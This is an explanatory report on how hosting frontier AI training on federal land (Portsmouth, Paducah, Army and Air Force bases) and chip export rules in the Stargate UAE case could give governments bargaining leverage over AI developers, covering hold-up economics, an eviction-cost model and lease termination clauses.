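# Government leverage over AI developers that comes from hosting their training compute

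## Governments as hosts of AI training

Training a large AI model takes a data center with a great deal of electricity, and since 2025 the United States government has offered private companies land for such data centers at retired uranium plants, in parts of its nuclear weapons complex and on Army bases with space to spare. Such a state is a host government, meaning one that owns the land, power supply, building or machines that an AI developer uses for training. An AI developer is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

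Hosting AI training may give a government leverage over developers, meaning the ability to get concessions by threatening a loss they cannot easily avoid. As a landlord, the government may be able to send in inspectors or end the lease, and a company halfway through training a model would have reason to worry about either. How much reason depends on what the government owns, who has signed contracts with whom, and whether the facilities have been built, which most have not.

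### What a training run needs

During a training run, many thousands of specialised chips work on one model at once, adjusting the numbers inside it a little at a time as it processes data. Training a frontier model takes weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so they need very fast network links, and a fault in one part of the cluster can hold up the rest. Engineers therefore regularly save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. If the power fails, the developer still has the last checkpoint but loses the work done since then and the time the machines stand idle. Almost all of the electricity turns into heat, so the cooling has to run as long as the chips do.

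OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it would take about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly the output of eight large nuclear reactors, at a campus planned for Pike County, Ohio, in and around the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant. The company expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely over existing power lines. Anything beyond that needs new power plants and transmission lines. OpenAI said it wants the capacity for frontier training and to meet growing demand for its products, so part of the campus would serve users instead of training models.

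A developer can truck chips away from a site but can't move the grid connection or the cooling plant, so it might matter who owns the land.

### Four depths of hosting

In the most limited form of hosting, the government provides only land, usually under a ground lease. This is a long lease under which the tenant builds on the land and owns the buildings until the lease ends. The Department of Energy's current offers work this way. *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes the terms of four solicitations from late 2025. The tenant finances, builds, owns, operates and eventually dismantles the data center under these terms. It also takes the land as is and must arrange its own connection to the grid.

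The Army uses a different statute, 10 U.S.C. 2667, to much the same effect. It allows a US military service to lease out land for commercial development if the service is keeping the land but does not currently need it, an arrangement called an enhanced use lease. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Army offers allow terms of up to 50 years. These leases also give the agency a right to inspect, and they require the tenant to restore the land at the end. Private ground leases are typically less strict on both points. The tenant can pay rent in cash or in kind, with goods or services such as electricity or computing.

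A government may own the power supply as well as the land, and Portsmouth could become an example. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter, quotes a securities filing by SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary developing the campus. Under the plan, a SoftBank affiliate would run about 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants for a vehicle owned jointly by the US Department of Commerce and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation. Owning the generators would give a government leverage over the site separate from the lease. But SB Energy also states in the filing that it has no agreement, binding or otherwise, with any government body on the funding, construction, ownership or operation of those plants.

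At the third level of hosting, the government owns the building and the tenant brings its own chips. At the fourth, the government also owns the computers, and the AI developer books time on them, much as a visiting scientist does on a national laboratory's supercomputer. None of the federal land offers includes government-owned computers.

The steps a government must take to use its leverage as a host depend on what it owns. If it owns the machines, it can shut a developer out by closing an account, but if it owns only the land, it has to send notices, wait out deadlines and perhaps go to court against a tenant that owns everything on the site.

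### From host government to AI developer

Governments usually sign with a site operator rather than with the company that trains the models. The operator leases the land, then finances, builds and runs the data center. At Portsmouth, the Department of Energy (2026) leases federal land to what it calls an "SB Energy-affiliated entity", and SB Energy is to build, own and operate the data centers. OpenAI leases the capacity from SB Energy for 20 years and says it starts paying only as finished capacity becomes available.

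This chain limits what a landlord's terms can do. Suppose the department's lease gave its inspectors access to the computing halls, or required the occupant to report certain experiments. OpenAI would have promised the department nothing, so the department could enforce those terms only against its own tenant, and the tenant could press OpenAI only as far as OpenAI's own lease allowed. For a term to reach the AI developer, the government has to require the operator to write it into the sublease and the service contracts, and the operator has to get the developer to sign them. An operator that failed to do so would be in breach of its own lease and have no right to enforce the term against the developer.

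Under American property law, a sublease generally ends when the lease above it ends, unless the head landlord has agreed to leave the subtenant in place. A dispute between the government and the operator could therefore cause an AI developer to lose its building, even if the developer never accepted any federal terms. By contrast, the government can set rules for the developer's conduct through these leases only if the operator and the developer agree to them.

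The companies in the Portsmouth chain are linked by investments and a guarantee as well as by leases. In Renaissance Capital's investor profile *SB Energy*, the company names OpenAI and SoftBank as strategic investors, so the AI developer at the site owns part of its landlord. Nvidia, which supplies the chips, is also an investor. According to the Cape Fear Advisors newsletter, it also guarantees up to $105 billion of the tenant's obligations if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay. A federal threat against the operator would worry all of these companies. The guarantee seems to offer little protection against such a threat, since the triggers quoted in the newsletter concern a tenant that cannot pay and do not mention a government ending a lease.

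The chain is shorter when the government is a customer, because it signs a procurement contract directly with the seller of the service. Doran and colleagues list security controls, incident reporting, data handling rules and audit rights as the usual contents of these contracts. Perkins Coie found no such purchase in any of the Department of Energy's four solicitations, in which the government is only a landlord.

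### The American sites in December 2026

In April 2025 the Department of Energy identified sixteen of its sites as possible locations for data centers. That July it narrowed the list to Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). Portsmouth, one of the original sixteen, was not selected then but returned in March 2026 through a partnership tied to a trade agreement with Japan.

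Announcements about government sites for AI training often use the words "selection" and "partnership", but neither means that a company has a lease. Selection gives the company the right to negotiate, sometimes exclusively. Until the parties sign a lease, the company has no right to the land, and the government has none of a landlord's powers and can only withdraw from the negotiations.

Portsmouth is the only site where the government has described a lease as already in place. In its *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2025), a November environmental filing, the Department of Energy proposed to lease 189 acres under the Hall Amendment, which lets it lease out property it does not need at sites due for closure or a change of use. The department's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026), from April, states that Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC, evidently the SB Energy affiliate,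 "has leased" the land. The lease runs in phases, and in the first the tenant only studies whether it can build there.

OpenAI is also the only AI developer that any of these projects names as a tenant. It is much less certain that its first buildings will stand on federal land. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, reported for the Ohio public broadcaster WOUB that SB Energy's permit filings pointed to private parcels near the old plant. The federal Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) also lists two data center buildings on about 1,300 acres of private land next to the department's site, with the review due to finish in late January 2027. In November, Forster (2026) reported in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* that SB Energy had since cut the private acreage in its state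 permit application to under 500, partly to avoid a cultural site. Even on private land, the company needs an Army Corps of Engineers permit to disturb streams and wetlands, which gives that agency some leverage over the project as a regulator rather than a host.

Paducah, a closed enrichment plant in western Kentucky, is the most expensive of the four chosen sites whose plans are public. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. The investment firm Brookfield is to develop and operate the campus, and NextEra Energy is to build and own 2 gigawatts of gas generation. The announcement mentions neither a signed lease nor an AI developer, and the power agreement still needed approval from Kentucky's utility regulator. In *$100B data center campus coming to DOE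 land in Kentucky*, Tamborrino (2026) reports that computing would account for about 1.2 of the 1.8 gigawatts of utility capacity, and puts full construction in 2032, a year later than the department does.

In July, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River in South Carolina (NNSA, 2026). Amentum's partner is DC Blox, according to Fierce Network's *DOE greenlights $100B plan to turn Superfund site into data center*. NNSA said that the selection is not a final lease award, and it did not name an AI developer.

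The Army's two most advanced projects were also under negotiation in the spring. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) reports that the service conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle for Fort Bliss in Texas and the data center company CyrusOne for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and opened exclusive negotiations with each. It again mentions no AI developer. In November the Army offered land on nine more bases, which Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026) lists as Lewis-McChord, Bragg, Pine Bluff, Hood, McCoy, Rucker, Blue Grass, Tooele and Sierra. The Army prefers bids that pair a data center with a power plant and will discard bids for a data center alone. Some of these bases may not attract bids, since some bases in a separate Air Force offer drew none.

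| Site | Land | Planned size and date | Stage, with date | AI developer named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, federal part | 189 acres | Part of a 10 GW campus; first 800 MW in 2028, perhaps on private land | Leased, under assessment (April 2026) | OpenAI, for most of the campus | Department of Energy; OpenAI |
| Paducah | About 785 acres on offer | 1.8 GW; 2031 or 2032 | Companies selected (July 2026) | None | Department of Energy; Perkins Coie |
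| Savannah River | 250 to 450 acres expected | 1 GW, with about 2 GW of generation | Negotiating a lease (July 2026) | None | NNSA; Perkins Coie |
| Idaho | 44,000 acres on offer | Left to bidders | Applications due November 2025, selections expected that December | None in the solicitation | Perkins Coie |
| Oak Ridge | About 245 acres on offer | Left to bidders | Proposals due December 2025 | None in the solicitation | Perkins Coie |
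| Fort Bliss | About 1,384 acres | First operation in fiscal 2027 | Negotiating a lease (March 2026) | None | U.S. Army |
| Dugway | About 1,201 acres | First operation in fiscal 2029 | Negotiating a lease (March 2026) | None | U.S. Army |
| Nine further Army bases | Unused parts of each base | Left to bidders; 25-year leases, extension possible | Open until January 18, 2027 | None | Cook |

### How much frontier training the government hosts today

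As far as public documents show, no frontier training takes place at these American sites. Most of the projects were still in negotiation or at an earlier stage when their sponsors last described them. At Portsmouth, satellite images that Cape Fear Advisors dated to late October and early November showed cleared ground near the first two building footprints but no foundations. SB Energy classes 8.0 of the 8.8 gigawatts in its portfolio as contracted but not yet under construction. The government-hosted share of frontier training worldwide is hard to estimate because AI developers rarely disclose where they trained a particular model, and some states own data centers or supercomputers outright.

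The leverage therefore lies almost entirely in the future, and at Portsmouth it may stay small for some time. In a draft term sheet for the campus, Pike County (2026) expects up to seventeen data center buildings. The permit application covers two of them, on private land that now totals somewhat under 500 acres. At the same density, the 189-acre federal plot would hold about one building, or a seventeenth of the campus. This estimate is crude and would be out of date as soon as the department leased more land, which its officials seem to expect, since they call the 189 acres "Batch 1".

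## Why sunk investment gives a host bargaining power

Most of the companies negotiating for federal land could still walk away and lose little more than what they have paid surveyors and lawyers. Once a company has built data halls, substations and cooling systems, leaving costs it billions of dollars. Economists have studied this shift in bargaining power since the 1970s, mostly in mines and factories abroad. Their work gives good reason to expect a host government's leverage to rise sharply when a data center is built. It also gives some reason to doubt that the leverage stays high.

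### The obsolescing bargain and the hold-up problem

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how the terms between a multinational company and a host country change over time. For example, before a copper mine opens, the company has more bargaining power because it can take its money and engineers to another country, and nobody knows yet whether the mine will be profitable. The government therefore offers low taxes and a long concession. Once the mine is producing, the risk has passed and the company can't move it, so the government can ask for more and the company will usually pay. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, describe it as turning the company's assets into hostages. Vernon developed the idea for natural resources, as Eden (2000) notes, and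 later researchers disagreed about whether it applies beyond them.

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian (1978) analysed the same problem between private firms in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. In their example, a printer installs a press to serve one publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. That just covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 to run it. The press would be worth only $1,000 a day elsewhere, so the printer does better to stay as long as the publisher pays more than $2,500. The publisher can therefore cut the price by almost $3,000 a day without losing the printer. If a second publisher would pay $3,500 for the same service, the first can cut the price by only $2,000.

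Economists call this the hold-up problem. Oliver Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), stressed that each side can become dependent on the other. Both can choose among many partners before signing a contract, but afterwards both have invested in the relationship and neither can replace the other cheaply.

Shotts (2015) treats political risk as a form of hold-up, since a government can change its policies after a company has invested. Firms usually protect themselves from hold-up by merging with the other party, writing a detailed contract or relying on a long relationship. Shotts argues that these defenses often work badly against a state, because states are sovereign and many politicians have short time horizons. At Portsmouth, for example, OpenAI could buy a stake in its landlord, SB Energy, but not in the Department of Energy, which is SB Energy's landlord.

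A host can also sign an investment treaty that limits its freedom to change the terms of deals it has made. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal examine such treaties in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*. They suggest that a few poor countries may be able to tip all the others into signing, which leaves every one of them worse off.

### Why many firms kept their bargaining power

Later research found that many companies kept their bargaining power after they had invested. Stephen Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Companies and governments bargained much as Vernon had described, but the companies' power did not steadily decay as it had in mining and oil. Where technology kept changing, or where a subsidiary belonged to a cross-border production network,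 their power decayed slowly if at all and sometimes grew. A government that seized such a factory would have the building but might not get newer machines or a buyer for the parts.

Eden and colleagues propose a different model, in which companies and governments keep bargaining over particular policies instead of settling everything around the first investment.

A frontier data center resembles both a mine and a factory. Its grid connection and cooling plant are about as fixed as a mine shaft. But its chips need replacing within a few years, and the AI developer keeps its know-how whatever happens to the building.

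### What eviction would cost

A simple model shows how these things fit together. If a host evicts a tenant, the tenant loses:

*S + rT − C*

Here *S* is the sunk investment, meaning money spent on the site that the tenant can't recover by moving or selling. The monthly value of the lost computing is *r*, the number of months needed to replace it is *T*, and *C* is any compensation the government pays. The total is the most a tenant should be willing to give up to stay, so it limits what the host can demand. The host will usually get less, because the tenant can bargain too.

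The tenant must also believe the host's threat to evict it. By evicting the tenant, the host would lose rent, perhaps electricity, and the confidence of the next company it hopes to attract. If the tenant knows the host could not bear that loss, it can refuse the host's demands, however large its own loss would be.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost of a campus with 1 gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land, buildings, labor and electrical equipment. That still looks about right. In June 2026, the manufacturer Foxconn put the cost of a gigawatt with Nvidia's newer chips at $47 billion (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*).

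The example simplifies by assuming that the tenant can salvage all of the $30 billion and none of the $14 billion. In practice, some racks and cables may not suit another hall, and the tenant could sell some of its generators. A lease that requires the tenant to clear the land would increase its loss.

A reasonable starting point for *r* is the cost of a month of computing, since a company would not normally buy computing that it valued at less than its price. In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that a 1-gigawatt data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year to own and run, or about $0.7 billion a month for the whole site. On the same inputs, electricity, which an evicted tenant would stop buying, makes up only about $50 million of that monthly cost.

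The harm from losing the campus depends on how much other computing the developer has. If the campus is 5% of the developer's computing, the developer has 20 gigawatts in all. It can move urgent work to other sites and drop the least important work, so the example values a lost month at cost and assumes the developer needs six months to find new space for the chips. If the campus is 60% of its computing, the developer has only about 1.7 gigawatts, and losing the site would delay its next frontier model. The example then values a lost month at twice its cost and assumes replacement takes 18 months, which is the time Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* gives between clearing the land and running the first two buildings at a campus in Abu Dhabi.

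| | Site is 5% of the developer's computing | Site is 60% | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*, works that can't move | $14 billion | $14 billion | Epoch AI; that none of it can move is assumed |
| *r*, value of a lost month | $0.7 billion | $1.4 billion | Epoch AI's yearly cost divided by 12; the doubling is assumed |
| *T*, months to replace | 6 | 18 | 6 is assumed; 18 follows Epoch AI's Abu Dhabi timeline |
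| *C*, compensation | $7 billion | $7 billion | Assumed, half of the works |
| Loss from eviction | $11.2 billion | $32.2 billion | Calculated |
| Cost of all the developer's computing | $880 billion | $73 billion | Calculated at $44 billion per gigawatt |
| Loss as a share of that | 1.3% | 44% | Calculated |

The building and the lease are the same in both columns. When the developer depends on the site, its loss is about three times as large in dollars but more than thirty times as large as a share of everything it has. Few companies could survive a loss of 44%, but a company could survive a loss of 1.3% and might well prefer it to letting a government decide how it trains its models.

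The doubling of *r* is the least well supported of these assumptions. Without it, the loss in the 60% case falls to $19.6 billion, or about 27% of the developer's computing, which would still be very hard to bear. If the tenant had to leave its chips behind, the loss would rise by up to $30 billion in either case.

Compensation would only partly protect the tenant. The amount a court would award depends on the lease and on constitutional law, but even if the government paid for the fixed works in full, the tenant would still lose $4.2 billion in the 5% case and $25.2 billion in the 60% case from the months without computing.

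The example also treats the tenant as one company, but at Portsmouth the losses would fall on several. SB Energy and its lenders would lose the buildings, while OpenAI, which pays only for finished capacity, would lose the months of computing and stop paying rent. A federal threat would therefore put the most pressure on the operator at first. It would pressure OpenAI only if OpenAI could not quickly rent the same capacity elsewhere.

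### How the leverage changes over a lease

Developers can spread training over several sites. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across multiple data centers, according to its 2023 technical report. The chips in each group divided the model among themselves, which requires very fast links. Each group processed different data, and the groups combined their results over Google's own network. If one site closes, a developer that can do this loses only part of its computing and can continue from the last checkpoint with the rest, so *r* and *T* both fall. This protects the developer only if the sites have different landlords, because five campuses on federal land are all leased from the same government.

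A site's share of a developer's computing also tends to shrink. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a developer's total computing grew at the same pace, a campus that held 60% of it would hold 7.5% after 21 months, assuming the campus's own capacity stayed the same. The host would then have the most leverage soon after the campus opened and would lose some with each new campus elsewhere. In Vernon's account, the host's power grows once the investor has built, but here it could peak and then fall within two years.

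Chips need replacing long before a typical data center lease ends. Epoch AI's cost model gives an annual cost of about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The Army is now offering 25-year leases, so at those lifetimes a tenant that stayed for the whole term would replace its chips roughly four to eight times. Each time, it could put the new chips somewhere else. A host that had treated its tenant badly could be left with old machines and a half-empty building. Kobrin found something similar in industries with fast-changing technology.

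The tenant is most exposed just after it has installed new chips. Even if it removes them all, they lose value in storage. Assuming a five-year life, $30 billion of hardware loses about $0.5 billion a month.

The host may come to depend on the tenant as well. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a developer at any of the nine bases in the Army's November offer must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. A base commander who relied on the developer's generators would have to replace them before evicting it. In-kind rent, which the Army prefers to cash according to CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission*, can have the same effect. Any tenant can pay cash, but a landlord may find it hard to replace a computing service that its staff use every day.

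The Air Force depends less on its tenants than the Army does. In its recent offer of 4,700 acres in Alaska, it asked for cash rent at market value. For its earlier offer at five bases, the U.S. Air Force's *AI Data Centers FAQ* states that the Air Force neither requires nor guarantees its own use of the data centers. It did want first refusal on any on-site power during a grid outage, according to Arnold Air Force Base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. On these terms, the Air Force could evict a tenant and lose mainly rent and a source of backup power, which would make its threats more credible than the Army's, at least in this respect.

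### Before anything is built

Before construction, the tenant has invested nothing and has no computing to replace, so the formula gives a loss of about zero. A company that dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. In October 2025, the Air Force offered land at five bases for up to 50 years (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*). The bases were Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia and McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. Projects had to cost at least $500 million and need at least 100 megawatts (Inside Defense, *Air Force planning to lease land at bases*).

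Arnold received no proposals by the deadline of May 29, 2026, and the base announced this on June 1, according to Tullahoma News' *No AI Data Center at Arnold*. Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*, the base's own statement, attributes the outcome to the responses of the companies that had taken part in the selection process, but it doesn't describe their objections or give results for the other four bases. The Air Force had picked all five partly for their infrastructure and on the basis of a market analysis, so it presumably expected some interest.

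Companies stayed away from Arnold, but this is weak evidence that they feared eviction. Carlyle and CyrusOne had agreed about two months earlier to negotiate enhanced use leases with the Army at Fort Bliss and Dugway, so this type of lease does not by itself deter investors. Arnold may just have lacked something they needed. CoStar reports that Nancy Morgan, a former chief data officer of the US intelligence community, told investors that a military site works only if power, water, fiber, environmental compliance and the base's mission all fit.

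In the same CoStar article, Stav Gaon of the investment bank Academy Securities warned about ground leases that let the landlord periodically reset the rent to market value. Such resets have left some tenants in financial distress. This is a mild form of hold-up, since the tenant has to pay the new rent or leave its building behind.

Arnold suggests that a government offering ordinary land has to compete for tenants, including against private landowners. Companies can therefore ask for limits on eviction, or for generous compensation, while they are still free to leave. If one base grants such terms, others may have to match them, much as Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal describe for investment treaties. The government could then give up much of its future leverage before a tenant has spent anything. It would be better able to refuse such terms if its site had a large power supply ready for use.

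### Two governments and one campus in Abu Dhabi

The best foreign example is a campus in the United Arab Emirates, where one government hosts the computing and another controls the supply of chips. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a 1-gigawatt data center there, part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, after the joint venture that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank set up to build data centers.

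Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. It projects that the full gigawatt will cost $37.9 billion, with the first 200 megawatts running in December 2026 and the rest around the start of 2028. If the Emirati side owns the chips as well as the halls, OpenAI has little sunk investment to lose. The Emirates could still cut it off quickly, and OpenAI would then lose the use of that computing power until it found more elsewhere.

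G42 has invested far more money in the campus, and the United States can use this as leverage against it. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that construction was already under way in October 2025, while the American export rules for advanced chips remained undefined. G42 was therefore paying for data halls without knowing whether it could get the chips to fill them. According to The Straits Times, the United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for chips and other technology.

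The American government relaxed the rules in July 2026 through *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register. Emirati government agencies can now receive advanced chips without a license, and so can eight American companies (including OpenAI and Oracle) and their subsidiaries. G42 and the related company Core42 have the same permission only until April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again.

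That deadline seems to be working. By September, G42 was in early talks about bringing in American majority owners or setting up a new company in the United States, but had decided nothing, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026). Changing the majority owner would be a very large concession and would weaken the Emirates' control over the campus.

The American leverage should also last longer than a landlord's usually does, because G42 will need new chips every few years. But the rule governs exports and transfers, so letting the permission lapse would apparently stop new deliveries without switching off the chips already in place. Governments also don't always use the leverage they have. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing the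 controls. The Commerce Department cites the Emirates' help in the war with Iran and their investments in America in the rule, so it may have seen the change partly as a reward.

The American controls give OpenAI some protection against its host. If the Emirati government cut off an American developer, it would risk its own supply of chips, so a threat to do so is less credible. But the controls also give the American government leverage over OpenAI, because the rule requires everyone who uses a license-free shipment to be on the approved list.

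Iran has shown that a government can threaten a data center without hosting or supplying it. Its attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates in March 2026, and in April its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that the Emirates will now probably spread most of the 5 gigawatts over several places, although G42 says work is going ahead as planned. Several smaller sites would be harder to destroy, but OpenAI would still depend on the same host government at each one.

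The Emirates may soon have other ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and the use of AI in public services. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. An Emirati fund that bought shares in OpenAI would lose money if the government cut off the company's computing. The government could then also pressure OpenAI by withholding money from the next round.

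## Ending a lease by revocation, termination for convenience or default

A host can threaten eviction only if it has a legal way to evict. American agencies have three main ways to end a deal early. Revocation ends a lease when the tenant is not at fault, under a power granted by the lease or a statute. Termination for default ends a lease because the tenant broke one of its terms and failed to fix the breach. Termination for convenience comes from government purchasing, where an agency uses it to stop buying something it no longer wants and pays the seller a limited settlement.

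Agencies do not always distinguish these terms. The Department of the Navy (2023) drafted a 50-year ground lease for a public hospital on Guam that describes the Navy's power of revocation as a right to "terminate at the convenience of the Government." The Navy would owe the tenant nothing under that clause, whereas a company selling to the Navy would get a settlement if its contract were terminated for convenience. The published version is unsigned, and the tenant, the government of Guam, is not a typical developer. But the Navy used its general form for leasing out land, so the lease gives a fair idea of the terms a data center company might be offered.

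| | Revocation | Termination for default | Termination for convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Leases | Leases (purchases have their own version) | Purchases |
| Trigger | The landlord's decision | The tenant's breach | The agency no longer wants what it ordered |
| Notice | 90 days in the Navy lease | Notice of the breach, then notice of termination | Written notice with an effective date; no minimum period |
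| Time to cure | None | 60 days in the Navy lease, less if safety or security requires it | None |
| Payment | None in the Navy lease | None in the Navy lease | Costs so far, some profit on them, and the cost of winding up |

### Military leases

By default, 10 U.S.C. 2667, the U.S. Code's *Leases* provision for the armed forces, limits a lease to five years and requires it to let the Secretary of the service revoke it at any time. The Secretary can allow a longer lease after finding that it will promote the national defense or be in the public interest. Omitting the power to revoke requires a separate finding under the same test, so a 50-year lease can still be revocable at any time.

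The statute sets no notice period and requires no payment to a tenant whose lease the Secretary revokes. It allows the lease to give the tenant the first right to buy the property if the Secretary revokes in order to sell it. The rest depends on the terms of the lease.

An Army rule goes further than the statute. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), it repeats the requirement for a revocation clause and the exception to it, then adds that the Secretary of the Army can revoke the lease during a national emergency "in any event." At least one declared national emergency has been in force continuously since 1979, when President Carter declared one over Iran. Read literally, the rule would let the Army revoke any of its leases today, including those whose tenants had negotiated away the ordinary revocation clause. A court might well require the emergency to have some connection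 to the land, but a tenant would be unwise to rely on that if the Army still applies the rule.

The Secretary does not have to revoke a lease personally. In a 2003 appeal to the ASBCA, the board that hears military contract disputes, a tenant objected after the Army took back part of the leased land. The Army had warned the tenant that any further work there would be at the tenant's own expense and would count as trespass. The tenant argued that only the Secretary could revoke the lease, and only in full. But an Army regulation delegates the power to the commanding general of the Army Corps of Engineers and to the Corps' director of real estate. A data center operator might therefore have to take a threat of revocation from an Army real estate office seriously.

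### Energy Department leases

The U.S. Department of Energy has more freedom in setting lease terms. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) cites section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act and 40 U.S.C. 1304(b) as authority to grant leases and easements. Section 161g gives the department a general power to lease out property, without limiting the term or requiring a revocation clause. Section 1304(b) covers transfers of land to states and localities to widen roads, and seems of little use for a data center.

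The department can therefore promise a tenant at the start, without making any special finding, that it will never revoke the lease. It can also ask for any termination right the tenant will accept.

Portsmouth comes under a stricter law, the Hall Amendment (42 U.S.C. 7256), which limits a lease to ten years. The Secretary of Energy can include an option to renew for longer after finding that this serves national security or the public interest. OpenAI has agreed to lease capacity on the campus for 20 years, so any campus buildings on the federal plot would probably outlast the first term of the land lease and depend on a renewal.

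The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), its offer of land at Oak Ridge, leaves most of the grounds for termination to the final lease but is specific about foreign influence. The department may require clauses that oblige the tenant to give advance notice of new directors, new debts to lenders in a "foreign country of concern" (a group that includes China and Russia), and equipment from such a country that will connect to the internet. If the department finds a risk in its review that it can't sufficiently reduce, it may terminate the lease, and the tenant cannot appeal the review decision.

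These duties extend to the tenant's project partners. If an AI developer joined the bid as a partner, the tenant would have to report changes to the developer's board as well as its own. The department could threaten to end the lease because of who sits on that board, even if the developer had never signed anything with the government.

### The clauses available to the public

The public notices for AI sites leave out the most important wording, the lease clauses themselves. The Department of the Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), its January notice offering land at four installations, refers bidders to an attached sample lease for these. It warns that "substantive lease terms and clauses are not subject to further negotiation." The Army nevertheless opened exclusive negotiations with Carlyle and CyrusOne two months later. Those talks may mostly concern rent,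 which the notice leaves open to discussion.

In DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*, an Army spokesperson said the leases would be the first enhanced use leases for data centers on its bases, so there is no earlier Army data center lease to consult. Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, told the outlet that the government seemed to control most elements of the deal.

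The Air Force has published even less. The listing for its five-base offer, the Department of Defense's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025), attaches only the request itself. The Department of the Air Force's *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development at Joint Base Elmendorf Richardson* (2026), which covers its land in Alaska, lists five files, none of them a draft lease. Summaries of the answers to bidders mention government termination rights and protections for lenders but don't give the terms of either. The Oak Ridge request has an appendix for a draft ground lease, but in the October 2025 version that appendix contains only a heading and an introductory sentence.

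That makes the Navy's hospital lease the best guide to the wording. It gives the government several ways out:

- **Revocation at will.** The government may end the lease on 90 days' notice, without liability and without any breach by the tenant. It gives up this right once the tenant documents that it has approval to enter into financing contracts.
- **Federal need.** The government may also end the lease on 90 days' notice if it needs the land for federal use or if the tenant's use conflicts with federal program purposes. Once the tenant has financing, the government will "modify" this right, but the lease does not define the change.
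- **Emergency.** In a war or declared national emergency, the lease becomes subject to any government right, "existing now or in the future," to control, take over or use the premises. The clause creates no such right itself, but a tenant would find it harder to object to one that Congress created later. Financing does not affect it.
- **Default.** The government must normally give the tenant 60 days to cure a breach.

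Commercial leases often give more time to a tenant who has started a repair that can't be finished within the cure period. The Navy's default clause explicitly covers such a tenant but lets the government terminate the lease. This may be a drafting error, but it would be expensive for a tenant who signed the lease.

If the Navy terminates the lease for default and the tenant is later found not to have been in breach, the lease treats the termination as a revocation at will, which carries no liability. A company wrongly accused of a breach could therefore lose its site and receive nothing under the clause. It is unclear what would happen if the government had already given up its right to revoke at will, because the clause would then rely on a right that no longer existed. The tenant keeps its right to claim compensation under federal law, and the Constitution may require some payment whatever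 the lease says.

When a lease at Oak Ridge ends, whether early or at full term, the government may keep any buildings it wants without paying for them. The tenant must remove the rest at its own expense, restore the land to its original condition and pay for any cleanup. Officials may then monitor the restored land, typically for more than five years.

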